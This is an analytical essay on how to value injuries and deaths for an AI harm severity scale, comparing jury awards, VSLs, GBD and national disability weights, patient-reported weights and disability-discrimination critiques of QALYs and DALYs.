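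There are two other reasons for some caution about the study. Exxon paid for it while fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, so it had an interest in evidence that such awards are erratic, although the researchers say Exxon had no responsibility for their analysis. Also, simulated jurors don't talk to each other. In a later study of about 3,000 people that Sunstein describes, discussion raised dollar awards. In a case about a defective yacht, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as the highest amount any member had wanted before the discussion.

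Prevention values can have the same weakness. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that the dollar amounts people give, in valuation surveys as well as in jury rooms, mostly express how strongly they feel rather than an economic preference. This objection applies to values of a statistical life (VSLs) from surveys, but largely not to those from wage data, because workers actually accept the money and the risk.

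### An agency that used jury awards to value prevention

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has long used compensation for past injuries to estimate what preventing future ones is worth. In the 1970s it developed an Injury Cost Model to estimate the benefits of preventing nonfatal injuries. As Lawrence and colleagues documented it in 2018, the model adds medical costs, lost work, and pain and suffering. Pain and suffering usually makes up most of the total, and the model's main estimate of it comes from jury awards. Aiken and Zamula, in *Valuation of Quality of Life Losses Associated with Nonfatal Injury*, also used awards made after injuries to value the quality of life that consumers lose.

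Lawrence and colleagues wanted a figure for pain because medical costs and lost wages leave out some of what an injured person loses, such as a paralysed person's ability to hug a spouse. Counting only these two would also assign a value of zero to an injury that causes pain but needs no treatment or time off work.

The model's builders collected 1,986 cases involving consumer products, decided or settled between 1988 and 1995. In 655 of them, they could work out the jury's award for pain and suffering by subtracting medical costs and lost income from the total award. The average was $625,459 in 1995 dollars and the median was $96,761, because a few very large awards pulled the average up. They fitted a regression that predicts the logarithm of the pain-and-suffering award from the type of injury, the financial losses and some features of the case. Juries seemed to award more against businesses,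 so the builders assumed an individual defendant in the model.

For the loss of a finger or toe with $2,000 in costs, the regression predicts $57,000 for pain and suffering. For severe brain damage, it predicts between $342,000 and $2,076,000. Financial losses strongly affect these figures, so a cut or bruise comes to $1,180 if the victim lost $100 and $3,900 if they lost $1,000. That may be sensible if higher bills indicate a worse injury, but it also means that the same cut is assigned a larger amount for pain and suffering where medicine is expensive.

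The CPSC's model has a second method, which converts QALYs into money, and Lawrence and colleagues work through a broken shoulder both ways. By the first method, a woman in her early forties who goes to hospital with this injury has a 25.07% chance of permanent disability. The predicted award is $124,793 if she is disabled and $62,323 if she isn't, so on average it is

0.2507 × $124,793 + 0.7493 × $62,323 = $77,984.

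By the second method, a woman of about the same age loses 0.0606 QALYs in the first year, 0.1496 over the next four years and 0.6954 over the rest of her life, after discounting later years by 3% a year. That comes to 0.9056 QALYs, or about 11 months of healthy life. The value of a QALY comes from the VSL the commission was using, $8.7 million in 2014 dollars, which works out at roughly 27 QALYs for a life. In 2010 dollars each QALY is worth $292,442, so the broken shoulder comes to

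0.9056 × $292,442 ≈ $265,000.

The jury figure is in 1995 dollars and the QALY figure is in 2010 dollars, but doubling the jury figure, which more than allows for the rise in pay over those years, still gives only $156,000. Both methods leave out medical bills and lost earnings, so those can't explain the gap. If the insurance argument is right, we would expect an award well below the prevention value. But one injury doesn't prove much, and jurors may have arrived at the lower sum for other reasons.

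Lawrence and colleagues defend the model by citing an earlier study of physical assaults, in which the two methods differed by only 5% on average across diagnoses. They also point out that juries hear detailed evidence about each victim's injuries and prospects, and that regressions can explain more than half of the variation in awards. However, the two methods' estimates for some diagnoses differed significantly. Those errors may cancel out when a regulator adds up the cost of thousands of mixed injuries, but they are the main concern for a severity scale, which is meant to compare one injury with another.

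The choice of cases also affects the numbers. Lawrence and colleagues left out 63 cases in which the jury awarded no more than the victim's financial losses, assuming that these juries doubted the claimed losses or partly blamed the victim. Including these cases would have cut the median for pain and suffering from $96,761 to $75,188. The researchers also left out deaths, because the victim isn't there to be compensated and state laws limit the awards in very different ways. A scale that relied on this method would still need a VSL to place death on it.

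### Is a child's life worth twice as much?

In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that its analysts should sometimes value a child's life at twice an adult's. Most estimates of the value per statistical life come from wages, and the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) argued that these don't apply to children, who have no jobs, don't control money and may not understand the risks. The main remaining evidence was surveys of parents, some of which suggested that parents would pay more to reduce a risk to a child than the same risk to an adult. The guidance put the value for somebody under 18 at $26 million.

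The commissioners approved the notice by three votes to two (CPSC, 2024). Richard Trumka, who voted for it, expected it to lead to stricter rules and told opponents in industry that "your values are not my values". In *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value*, he also predicted that every other agency with rules to protect children would follow.

Using the higher value could change whether a safety standard passes a cost-benefit test. If a new standard for cots cost $20 million for every death it prevented, it would fail at the adult value of $13 million and pass at $26 million. However, the guidance intended the higher value for sensitivity analysis, an extra calculation that shows whether a different assumption would change the result.

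The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, partly because of problems with the evidence (Federal Register, 2026). The doubling rested on four surveys, two of them from outside the United States. Respondents, who included parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida, answered questions about deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and contaminated food, not accidents with products. Some of the differences between adults and children were not statistically significant. The guidance also implied that the value of reducing a person's risk halves when they turn 18.

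The commission also had reasons unrelated to how much a child's life is worth. It wanted to match other agencies, follow recent executive orders and avoid losing in court, and it worried that the higher value would look like a way to justify rules the agency already wanted. In its press release, CPSC (2026), the commission called the reversal a return to "sound science and common sense" and accused the previous administration of double-counting children's lives.

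The criticisms of the surveys are fair, but they don't show that a child's life and an adult's have the same value. The single value that the commission returned to relies heavily on adults' wages, yet it is also applied to children, who earn none. With so little research on children, using the same value for both is as much a policy choice as doubling the value for one of them. There is a good moral case for equal treatment, but wage data can't be used to support it.

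A developer can make this choice without noticing. If an AI harm scale counts deaths using a VSL, a child's death and an adult's count equally. If it uses DALYs instead, the death of a child with 76 years left to live scores twice as high as that of an adult with 38 left. Counting DALYs also gives less weight to the deaths of older people, which American regulators have avoided doing openly since 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency caused an outcry by using a lower value for people over 65.

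## Do people in different countries agree on how bad an injury is?

The GBD study uses one set of disability weights for every country, which is easier to defend if people in different countries would give roughly the same answers. Salomon and colleagues concluded that they would. They analysed their five household surveys and their online survey separately, then compared each result with the result from all the answers combined. The correlation was 0.9 or higher for every survey except the one in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. The Tanzanian respondents had the least schooling on average and the online volunteers had the most, but the correlation between their results was still 0.89.

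This finding was important because many researchers had expected culture to make a large difference. But the figures slightly overstate the agreement, because each survey's answers were also part of the pool. Some surveys covered only a small part of a country: one rural subdistrict in Bangladesh, one island in Tanzania, and greater Lima in Peru. The low figure for Bangladesh is also hard to interpret because its answers were the noisiest. People there may have held much the same views as everyone else but expressed them less consistently.

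### What a high correlation leaves out

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and they can do that perfectly without being close to each other. Suppose people in three imaginary countries give these weights to four injuries:

| Injury | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost toe | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Broken wrist | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
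| Lost leg | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Spinal injury | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The correlation between any two of these countries is exactly 1. Yet people in country B rate every injury as twice as bad, compared with death, as people in country A do. People in country A rate a spinal injury as 30 times as bad as a lost toe, while people in country C rate it as less than four times as bad. A developer would get the same ranking of injuries from any of the three columns, but the ratios would depend on which column the developer chose.

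The GBD correlations leave out even more, because the team calculated them from the states' positions on the line before converting those positions into weights. The conversion is logarithmic at the mild end, so doubling a weight of 0.01 moves a state by only about a tenth of the distance between the mildest and worst states. Some small weights could therefore double and others halve without lowering the correlation much. The household surveys also didn't ask about death, so they can't show whether people in different countries make the same trade-offs between disability and death, as Salomon and colleagues acknowledge.

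In 2013 the health economist Erik Nord objected that the GBD study had overstated international agreement. The dispute was still open when *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) reported the European survey that was used for the 2013 weights. Nord's objection seems right about the size of the differences between health states. The correlations are good evidence that people in very different places rank health states in a similar order, but weak evidence that they agree on how many times worse one state is than another.

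### How far apart the national weights are

*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 37,318 people online in 2019, is the largest national comparison in this group with a method close to the GBD's. The Japanese weights put health states in much the same order as the GBD 2013 weights (rank correlation 0.88), but 55 of the 226 comparable states differed by more than a factor of two, and 41 of those had a higher weight in Japan. Weights differed more than threefold for 23 states, and most of those with higher weights in Japan were injuries. The Japanese weight for a lost toe was 13 times the GBD weight. Weights for mental illness and drug dependence were generally lower in Japan.

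Europeans agreed with each other more closely. Between pairs of the four countries in the 2013 survey, the correlation ranged from 0.855 (Italy and the Netherlands) to 0.944 (Hungary and Italy). In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) surveyed another 3,994 Dutch people and found a rank correlation of 0.942 with the European weights, but 76 of 140 Dutch weights fell outside the European uncertainty intervals. Those intervals are narrow, so some of the weights outside them differ little in absolute terms. For example, the Dutch weight for a lost thumb is 0.027 and the European interval ends at 0.018. The two estimates differ by about four days of healthy life a year, but the Dutch weight is nearly double the European one.

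The weights furthest from the GBD's come from two other surveys. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 2,728 people face to face and 3,188 online. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) interviewed 677 people in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town. The next table compares weights from all these surveys. A dash means the study gives no matching weight. All the injuries are long-term, and the forearm, the second leg entry and the spinal injury are untreated.

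| Health state | GBD 2013 | Four European countries | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Cape Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost toe | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.080 | 0.252 | – |
| Lost thumb | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.093 | 0.272 | – |
| Lost leg, treated | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.096 | 0.409 | 0.200 |
| Broken forearm, untreated | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.473 | 0.488 |
| Mild depression | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.153 | 0.060 | 0.551 | – |
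| Lost leg, untreated | 0.173 | 0.188 | 0.219 | 0.233 | 0.629 | 0.504 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 0.173 | 0.145 | 0.427 | 0.708 | 0.361 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.215 | – | 0.232 | 0.300 | 0.669 | 0.405 |
| Severe brain injury | 0.637 | 0.604 | 0.517 | 0.455 | 0.829 | 0.536 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck, untreated | 0.732 | 0.648 | 0.709 | 0.707 | 0.912 | – |

South Korea looks a lot like the imaginary country C. Its weights have a correlation of about 0.80 with the GBD 2010 weights, but a spinal cord injury is less than four times as bad as a lost toe in the South Korean weights, compared with more than 100 times as bad in the GBD 2013 weights.

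### Values, living conditions or survey methods?

People in two countries may disagree about how bad an injury is because they care about different things, or because the same injury has different consequences where they live. They may also only appear to disagree because researchers measured their views differently.

Differences in method probably explain most of the Korean result. Ock and colleagues produced four sets of weights for Korea in the same few months. The weight of 0.669 for complete hearing loss comes from paired comparisons that included "full health" and "being dead" as states. The weight was 0.350 when the researchers instead tied the comparisons to the GBD's question about health programmes, 0.701 when people rated states from 0 to 100, and 0.398 when people said what risk of death they would accept for a chance of a cure.

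The researchers preferred the first method partly because it was simple and spread the weights most evenly between 0 and 1, but there is no reason to think that diseases and injuries are spread evenly in severity. The method also seems to exaggerate mild states, since it gives somebody with no problems in any of five areas of health a weight of 0.116, about ten times the GBD weight for a lost thumb.

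A Chinese study found a smaller effect of the same kind. In *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed 39,446 questionnaires from Anhui province and used the GBD weights to convert the answers to the 0-to-1 scale. An earlier national study had used Chinese respondents' answers about death for the conversion. Its Anhui weights for mild anaemia and slightly impaired distance vision were about three times as high as those in the 2023 study, and He and colleagues suspect that the conversion method caused the difference. The weights for both conditions are close to zero, so a small difference between the studies produces a large ratio.

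Translation can also make countries appear to disagree when they don't. In Japan, a moderate infection had a weight of 0.424 and a severe one only 0.242. Nomura and colleagues think the Japanese descriptions may not have conveyed the difference in severity. If so, the gap between Japan and the GBD on moderate infections, which is more than eightfold and one of the largest, may have little to do with Japanese views of illness.

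Living conditions may explain some of the Cape Town results. An untreated broken forearm had a weight of 0.488 there, more than ten times the GBD figure, while severe intellectual disability had the lowest weight of all 51 health states. Neethling and colleagues suggest that people in the suburb valued physical mobility above mental functioning. An arm that never heals properly could leave somebody who depends on manual work unable to earn a living.

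But poverty can't explain why blindness had a lower weight than moderately impaired vision, or why losing several fingers (0.252) had more than four times the weight of losing both arms (0.058), with treatment in each case. The survey collected about 10,000 answers on 1,275 possible pairs, roughly eight per pair. The interviews were in English, although some people spoke Afrikaans at home. The correlation with the GBD weights was only 0.44, but this reflects sampling error and confusion as well as real disagreement. The interviewers never repeated a question, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

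The evidence for a real difference in values is strongest for Japan. Nomura and colleagues point to an older study in which 241 health professionals, policymakers, patients and carers in 14 countries ranked 17 conditions. The Japanese participants ranked amputation and blindness relatively high and depression and drug dependence relatively low, as the 2019 respondents did. The older study had only about 17 people per country, but it used a different method, so the pattern is less likely to be an artifact of the survey.

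Where values differ, people may also be judging something other than health. In Anhui the weight for mild cannabis dependence was 0.405, compared with 0.039 in the GBD list, and the weights for infertility were two or three times the GBD's. The study by He and colleagues links the cannabis weight to China's ban on the drug, and the infertility weights to a traditional saying that having no children is the worst way to fail one's parents. These are reasons to disapprove of a condition or dread it, but they don't show that a person who has it is less healthy.

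Nationality seems to matter, but the reason is unclear. Within the Netherlands, results for groups of different age, sex, education and health all had correlations above 0.95 with each other, higher than the correlations between the Dutch results and those from any of the other three countries in 2013. The difference could reflect national culture, but people in each country also read their own translation, and the 2013 researchers recruited Dutch people by email and the others through a link on a website.

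Anhui's disability weights had correlations of at least 0.985 with those of eight other Chinese provinces, and 0.871 with the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) weights. He et al. conclude that neighbouring provinces agree most, but their results only partly support this. Anhui and neighbouring Henan had twofold differences on only 4 of 206 health states. But Anhui had more twofold differences with two other neighbours, Jiangsu (10) and Hubei (14), than with distant Liaoning (7).

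### One set of weights or many?

Critics in global health policy also object to who chose the weights. In *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026) argue that DALY estimates give policymakers a "contested normative judgment" presented as fact. They want people from low- and middle-income countries, disability advocates and community representatives to take part in revising the weights.

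Their main evidence that the current weights misrepresent poor communities is the Cape Town survey, which is too noisy to support much of the argument. The complaint about who was asked doesn't depend on that survey. More than half of the respondents in the 2010 surveys answered online, and 44% of those were in the United States. Including more people won't help much if they find the questions confusing, which is why Neethling and colleagues call for simpler methods.

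The usual defence of a single set of weights is that comparing countries requires one. Suppose a faulty medical chatbot causes 1,000 people in Japan and 1,000 in the Netherlands to lose a leg, and all of them get treatment. With national weights, the Japanese injuries come to 96 DALYs a year and the Dutch ones to 37, even if the victims are in the same condition. A developer who used these totals to decide which fault to fix first would put Japanese users ahead of Dutch ones because survey respondents in the two countries had rated the injury differently.

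This is a good argument for using one set of weights, but it doesn't show that the set should be the GBD's. Nomura and colleagues think Japan's own weights may suit decisions within Japan. For comparisons between countries, they would keep a common set and add the Japanese answers to it. The Japanese survey had more respondents than all the 2010 surveys combined, so anyone pooling the answers would have to decide whether a country should count for more because it surveyed more people.

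### What a severity scale can rely on

Some of the order is stable across surveys. In every survey in the table that covered all six of the following injuries, the order from mildest to worst was a lost toe, a lost thumb, a treated lost leg, an untreated lost leg, a severe brain injury, and an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck. The Cape Town weights, which cover only three of the six, follow the same order. The order at the mild end is less certain because the Japanese weights for a lost thumb and a treated lost leg are almost equal.

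The order is less reliable across different kinds of loss. Blindness is rated worse than an untreated lost leg in the GBD, Japanese and Korean weights, and less bad in the other three columns. Mild depression is rated three or four times as bad as a treated lost leg in the GBD, European and Dutch weights, but less bad in the Japanese ones. In an AI harm scale, the choice of population to survey could therefore determine whether a developer treats physical or psychological harm as more serious.

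Suppose a developer sets boundaries at weights of 0.05 and 0.3. With the GBD, European, Dutch or Japanese weights, an untreated lost leg is in the middle level and the severe brain and spinal injuries are in the top level. A lost toe, a lost thumb and a treated lost leg are in the bottom level with the first three sets and in the middle level with the Japanese set. Blindness moves from the middle level to the top. The Korean weights would put everything in the table except the toe and the thumb in the top level, probably more because of the method than because Koreans judge these injuries differently.

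Whether one lost hand is worse than a thousand week-long illnesses also depends on which population the weights come from. With the GBD 2013 weights, a lost hand with treatment comes to 1.6 DALYs and the illnesses to 3.6, so the illnesses are worse. With the Japanese weights for a treated arm amputation and moderate diarrhoea, the hand comes to 40 × 0.144 = 5.8 DALYs and the illnesses to 1,000 × 0.250 × (7 / 365) = 4.8, so the hand is worse.

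Nobody knows how much countries would differ on how bad an injury is compared with death. In Japan, as in the European survey, people's answers about saving lives and preventing illness barely changed with the severity of the illness. In Cape Town, interviewers asked how many years of life people would give up to avoid a condition, and people tended to give up fewer years for the conditions that ranked as worse in the paired comparisons. The researchers in all these places, and in Anhui and the later Dutch study, therefore used the GBD's link between health conditions and death. A developer who uses any of their weights to say how many amputations are as bad as one death is relying on the answers of the GBD's online volunteers from 2010.

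## Do the valuations count disabled people for less?

Every disability weight above zero counts a year lived with a disability as less than a year of full health, whichever country's respondents supplied it. Critics object that this devalues disabled people. They may be objecting to the claim that causing a disability harms the person, or to the claim that saving a disabled person's life does less good than saving someone else's. A developer needs the claim about causing disability, because without it a chatbot whose advice led a user to lose a hand would have done little lasting harm. The developer can build a harm scale without the claim about saving lives, which many people would reject.

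In ordinary life, people can easily separate the harm of a disability from the worth of a disabled person's life. They can think it a serious wrong to blind someone through carelessness, and also think that a blind woman in a burning building has the same claim to rescue as her neighbours. The separation is harder to keep in calculations. If a year of blindness has a weight of 0.187, a blind person's year seems to be worth 0.813 of a sighted person's, and some standard methods multiply by that number.

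### Where the discount comes from

QALYs multiply each year of life by its quality, so they give less credit for extending a life in worse health. Suppose two people have heart attacks on their 60th birthdays, a hospital can save only one of them, and either would then live to 80. One is healthy and the other has a disability that gives each year a quality of 0.4. The gains are

healthy patient: 20 × 1 = 20 QALYs

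disabled patient: 20 × 0.4 = 8 QALYs.

This result follows from the multiplication and doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced. A mild disability would produce it too, with a smaller gap.

Turner and colleagues note that the same ethical concern applies to DALYs. But whether a DALY calculation includes the discount depends on what the analyst is calculating. Esposito and Hassoun show this with a similar pair of patients in *Measuring Health Burden without Discriminating Against the Disabled*. If both patients die, each death counts as 20 years of life lost (YLL), because the formula does not include the person's health before death. If the disabled patient had lived with a disability weight of 0.6 since age 50, their lifetime total is higher, at 26 DALYs against 20, because it includes ten years of worse health before they died.

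The discount appears when the analyst calculates DALYs averted by comparing the future in which the patient dies with the one in which they live. The healthy survivor has no further DALYs, so the rescue averts 20. The disabled survivor lives 20 more years at a weight of 0.6, or 12 DALYs. The rescue therefore averts only 8, so the patient's existing disability in effect counts against saving them.

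Esposito and Hassoun's other example is more disturbing. The disabled patient still has a heart attack, but the healthy one has a stroke that would leave them alive with a disability weighted 0.7. Preventing the disability averts 20 × 0.7 = 14 DALYs and saving the life averts 8, so a hospital that maximised DALYs averted would let the disabled patient die. It would never let a healthy patient die to prevent a disability in the other, because no disability weight exceeds 1.

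The size of the discount depends on the weights, so it has changed with each revision. Saving a blind person with 20 years left to live averted 8 DALYs under the 1990 weight for blindness and averts about 16 under the 2013 weight. Disabled people therefore have an interest in weights that aren't exaggerated, but even an accurate weight produces some discount when analysts use it this way.

A developer could introduce the discount by accident. Suppose a medical chatbot gives the same fatal advice to two users who each had 20 years left to live, and one had a disability with a weight of 0.6. An incident database that adds up years of life lost would record 20 for each death. If the developer instead ranked faults by the DALYs that fixing them would avert, the disabled user's death would count as 8 and the other as 20. Both methods give the same result for healthy victims, so a developer who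 tested only those cases would not notice the difference.

### The person trade-off

The health professionals who set the GBD's 1996 weights had to compare disabled and healthy people's lives directly. They used a method called the person trade-off, which had two versions. In one, respondents imagined extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people by a year, and said how many people with a condition such as blindness would have to gain a year for the two programmes to be equally good. In the other, they said how many people the alternative programme would have to cure of blindness. If the answers are n and m, they imply these weights:

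from extending lives: weight = 1 − 1,000 / n

from curing people: weight = 1,000 / m

The procedure required the two answers to give the same weight. The 1990 weight for blindness, 0.600, implies that an extra year of life for 2,500 blind people is no better than an extra year for 1,000 sighted people. The same weight may sound reasonable when expressed as the other answer, curing about 1,667 blind people.

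Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, objected to this requirement. A respondent who thinks blind and sighted people's lives count equally will answer 1,000 to the question about extending lives, which gives blindness a weight of zero. To be consistent, the respondent must then say that no number of cures for blindness would be as good as the life-saving programme. A respondent who also believes blindness is worth curing therefore has to abandon one of the two beliefs. Arnesen and Nord argued that the method made people give answers that "violate their ethical beliefs and devalue the lives of the disabled".

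Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and four colleagues, who were running a European project on disability weights, replied in a letter to the *BMJ*. They denied that DALYs presuppose that disabled people's years are worth less, and wrote that the weights are meant to show how severe one condition is relative to another. If every condition had a weight of zero, preventing or curing a disability would bring no measurable benefit, and they thought that would be the real discrimination. But they accepted that the two questions were different and need not produce the same value.

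Their defence supports the claim that disability is a loss, but it doesn't justify asking people to trade disabled lives for healthy ones. Arnesen and Nord answered that they had criticised the questions, not the intentions behind them. They also quoted a 1997 defence of DALYs in which Christopher Murray, one of the measure's creators, and Arnab Acharya reported that people "prefer, after appropriate deliberation, to extend the life of healthy individuals".

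Part of the quarrel was about Arnesen and Nord's survey of 11 other participants after a 1998 workshop in Rotterdam, where researchers tried out the method. Essink-Bot and colleagues, who had organised the workshop, pointed out that 20 people had taken part and complained that nobody had asked the organisers. Arnesen and Nord replied that the organisers could hardly report what it was like to answer the questions. Eleven people from one workshop can't show how respondents in general felt about the questions. But the main objection doesn't depend on the survey, because the conflict between the two answers can be shown by arithmetic.

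The GBD researchers dropped the person trade-off for the 2010 round. Respondents instead answered questions about who is healthier and about the benefits of health programmes, and never had to choose between saving healthy people and saving disabled people. A respondent can say that a blind person is less healthy than a sighted person and still believe both lives are equally worth saving.

That largely answers Arnesen and Nord's objection to the survey. The discount remains in DALYs averted because it comes from how analysts use the weights afterwards. No respondent since 2010 has had to agree to multiply a blind person's remaining years by 0.813, but an analyst can still do so.

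### Is a disability always a loss?

Some critics also question the claim that disability makes a life worse. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 disabled people, and about 54% of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. They called this the "disability paradox", because outsiders expect such lives to go badly. Adaptation probably explains much of it. Turner and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's example of people with paraplegia, who suffer badly at first but pay less attention to their disability as they get on with their lives.

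The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes goes further and argues that physical disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it doesn't by itself make somebody worse off overall, any more than being gay does. On her view, it can still make particular things harder, and other people's treatment of disabled people can do great harm. One objection is that blinding somebody would then be harmless. Barnes replies that it is wrong to make a major change to somebody's body without their consent, partly because the transition can be painful and difficult, and that it would also be wrong to force a disabled person to become non-disabled.

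So even if Barnes is right, it is seriously wrong for a chatbot to cause a user to lose a hand. But on her view, a constant disability weight for the rest of the user's life would be hard to justify. Counting an untreated arm amputation for forty years gives 4.7 DALYs, while counting only two years of difficult adjustment gives about 0.24, so a supporter of the mere-difference view should object to most of the 4.7.

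A related position avoids the dispute about how good disabled lives are. *Disability discrimination and patient sensitive health related quality of life* (2022) draws on a definition of health as the absence of harmful disease, under which a disabled person isn't necessarily unhealthy. It also draws on the view that a life year gained should count equally whether or not the person is disabled, because what matters is how far treatment helps them realise their own potential for health.

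The usual reply to the disability paradox is that adaptation can hide a real loss. Three years after losing a hand, a pianist may be as cheerful as before, partly because she has stopped wanting to play. Most people would still say she had lost something. Salomon and colleagues mention a similar problem with asking patients to set disability weights. Patients know their own condition best but know less about the conditions they would have to compare it with, and those who have adapted may underestimate their loss of health.

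This reply is reasonable about the pianist, but it can go too far. If researchers treat every disabled person who reports a good life as having lowered their expectations, no testimony could ever count against the weights. Non-disabled people make mistakes too, and may picture the first terrible month when they try to imagine twenty years. A scale of health loss also measures something narrower than happiness, such as the pianist's inability to grip with her missing hand, however well her life is going.

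### What injured patients report

For most injuries, weights that use injured people's own reports are higher than the GBD's. They should be lower if the public exaggerated how bad injuries are. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, pooled six studies of 29,770 injured adults in Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

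Most of the patients completed a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which asks whether a person has no problems, some problems or extreme problems in each of five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. For some patients, the researchers translated answers from another questionnaire. They turned each set of answers into a score on the QALY scale and subtracted it from the average for people of the same age and sex. They did this at three, six and twelve months after the injury, and combined the results as

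first-year weight = 3/12 × w₃ + 3/12 × w₆ + 6/12 × w₁₂.

Among hospital inpatients, 22 of the 26 categories of injury that they could compare had higher weights than in GBD 2013, by between 1.1 and 22.2 times. Some of the results were:

| Injury | Inpatients' first-year weight | GBD 2013 long-term weight |
|---|---|---|
| Open wound | 0.133 | 0.006 |
| Broken collarbone, shoulder blade or upper arm | 0.153 | 0.035 |
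| Broken hip | 0.281 | 0.058 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck | 0.373 | 0.296 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck | 0.333 | 0.589 |
| Moderate brain injury | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| Severe brain injury | 0.194 | 0.637 |

The weights at twelve months were only slightly lower, so most of these patients' problems had lasted. This is good evidence that the GBD understates how severely a broken hip affects people who need hospital treatment.

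Patients' EQ-5D scores are weaker evidence against the disability paradox, because the patients didn't judge how bad their own lives were. The EQ-5D allows 243 combinations of answers, and researchers score each combination using other people's preferences (Lyons, Kendrick and colleagues, 2011, *Measuring the Population Burden of Injuries*). A patient who has adapted completely but still can't walk will therefore get a low score, whatever they think of their life.

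The table also overrepresents severe cases, because hospitals rarely admit people with small cuts. People with open wounds who went home from the emergency department had a weight of −0.023, meaning their health was slightly better than average for their age and sex. A developer who gave every cut in an incident database a weight of 0.133 would badly overstate the severity of most of them.

The results for the gravest injuries are the hardest to interpret. Their lower weights could mean that the public overestimates the effects of paralysis and brain damage, as the disability paradox would suggest. But severe brain injuries, implausibly, get no higher a weight than moderate ones. The EQ-5D has no question about memory or thinking, and the people with the worst injuries may be the least able to answer. Lyons and colleagues' British study, which is part of the pool, excluded people who could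 not consent for themselves from these calculations. The pool had too few people with amputations to calculate weights for them. Only six of the inpatients had lost an arm, so these data can't replace the GBD's weight for the chatbot user's injury.

Dipnall, Rivara and colleagues (2026) extended the method to children in *Pediatric disability weights following injury based on patient-reported data*, using data from 1,972 people aged 5 to 17 from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. A broken collarbone, shoulder blade or upper arm had a first-year weight of 0.070, less than half the adult figure, while the weight for a broken spine was almost the same as in adults (0.183 against 0.184). Some of the children had only visited an emergency department, whereas the adult weights in the comparison came from inpatients, so milder injuries may explain part of the difference.

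The three studies also measured loss from different starting points, which matters for victims who were already disabled. Gabbe and colleagues compared patients with the average for their age and sex. Dipnall and colleagues compared children with full health, because national averages for children gave inconsistent results and the Australian ones often made the weights negative. Both methods can attribute an old disability to a new injury. If a wheelchair user breaks a wrist, their difficulty walking would count as part of the harm. Lyons and colleagues instead asked patients to describe their health on the day before the injury and measured the change from there. People may misremember how healthy they were, but this method comes closest to measuring what the injury did to that person.

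### Damages for lost enjoyment

Many American courts let juries award damages for lost enjoyment of life, also called hedonic damages. In 2007 the law professors Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger argued that courts should not award them for disabling injuries. Citing research on how people adapt to disability, they said it usually reduces enjoyment of life much less than non-disabled jurors imagine. They also thought the awards reinforce the idea that a disabled life is a tragedy, and distract from the social barriers that make disabled people's lives harder. Their argument does not rule out damages for pain, medical bills and lost earnings.

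I expect most injured people would find this too strict, if only because total enjoyment can recover while something valuable stays lost, as with the pianist.

Abolishing these damages would also make it cheaper for a firm to injure people, unless a fine took their place. The argument is still a good reason not to borrow severity ratios from jury awards. A scale built on those awards, or on the jury-based figures in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's injury model, would include any mistaken beliefs jurors hold about disabled people's lives.

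Compensation schemes can also pay less to people who already have an impairment. Under the US federal schedule, a worker who has received 122 weeks of compensation for losing half the use of a hand, and then loses the hand completely, gets the remaining 122 of the 244 weeks allotted for a hand. Since 2004, California has held employers liable only for the share of a permanent disability that the work injury directly caused. Payments are lower under these rules because the new injury caused only part of the disability, which doesn't imply that the worker matters less.

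Deductions are harder to defend when the old and new impairments affect different parts of the body. The American Medical Association's *Guides* combine two whole-person ratings, a and b, as

combined rating = a + b × (1 − a).

Someone with a 40% impairment who suffers a new one of 20% has a combined impairment of 52%, so the new injury adds 12 points instead of 20. The GBD study combines disability weights in the same way. An untreated arm amputation adds 0.118 to the total for a person in full health, but only 0.096 for someone who is already blind. Over forty years, the amputation adds 4.7 DALYs for the first person and 3.8 for the second.

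The formula keeps totals below 1, but it always counts a new impairment for less when the person already has one. Yet a blind person who reads Braille and uses a cane may need their hands more than a sighted person does. Under the British tariff, by contrast, losing the sight of a second eye adds £88,000, four times the award for the first.

### Equal value for life years

The most direct remedy is to value every added year of life equally. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, does this with a measure called the equal value of life years. It gives each added year a quality of 0.851, the average for the US population, whatever the patient's health. Saving either of the two heart attack patients would then gain

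20 × 0.851 = 17.0.

The measure still counts improvements in quality during years the patient would have lived anyway, so curing blindness scores as high as it does in QALYs. Critics object that it ignores the quality of the added years. Two drugs that each extend life by ten years get the same score even if one causes constant nausea during those years. The institute reports QALYs alongside the measure so readers can see where the two differ.

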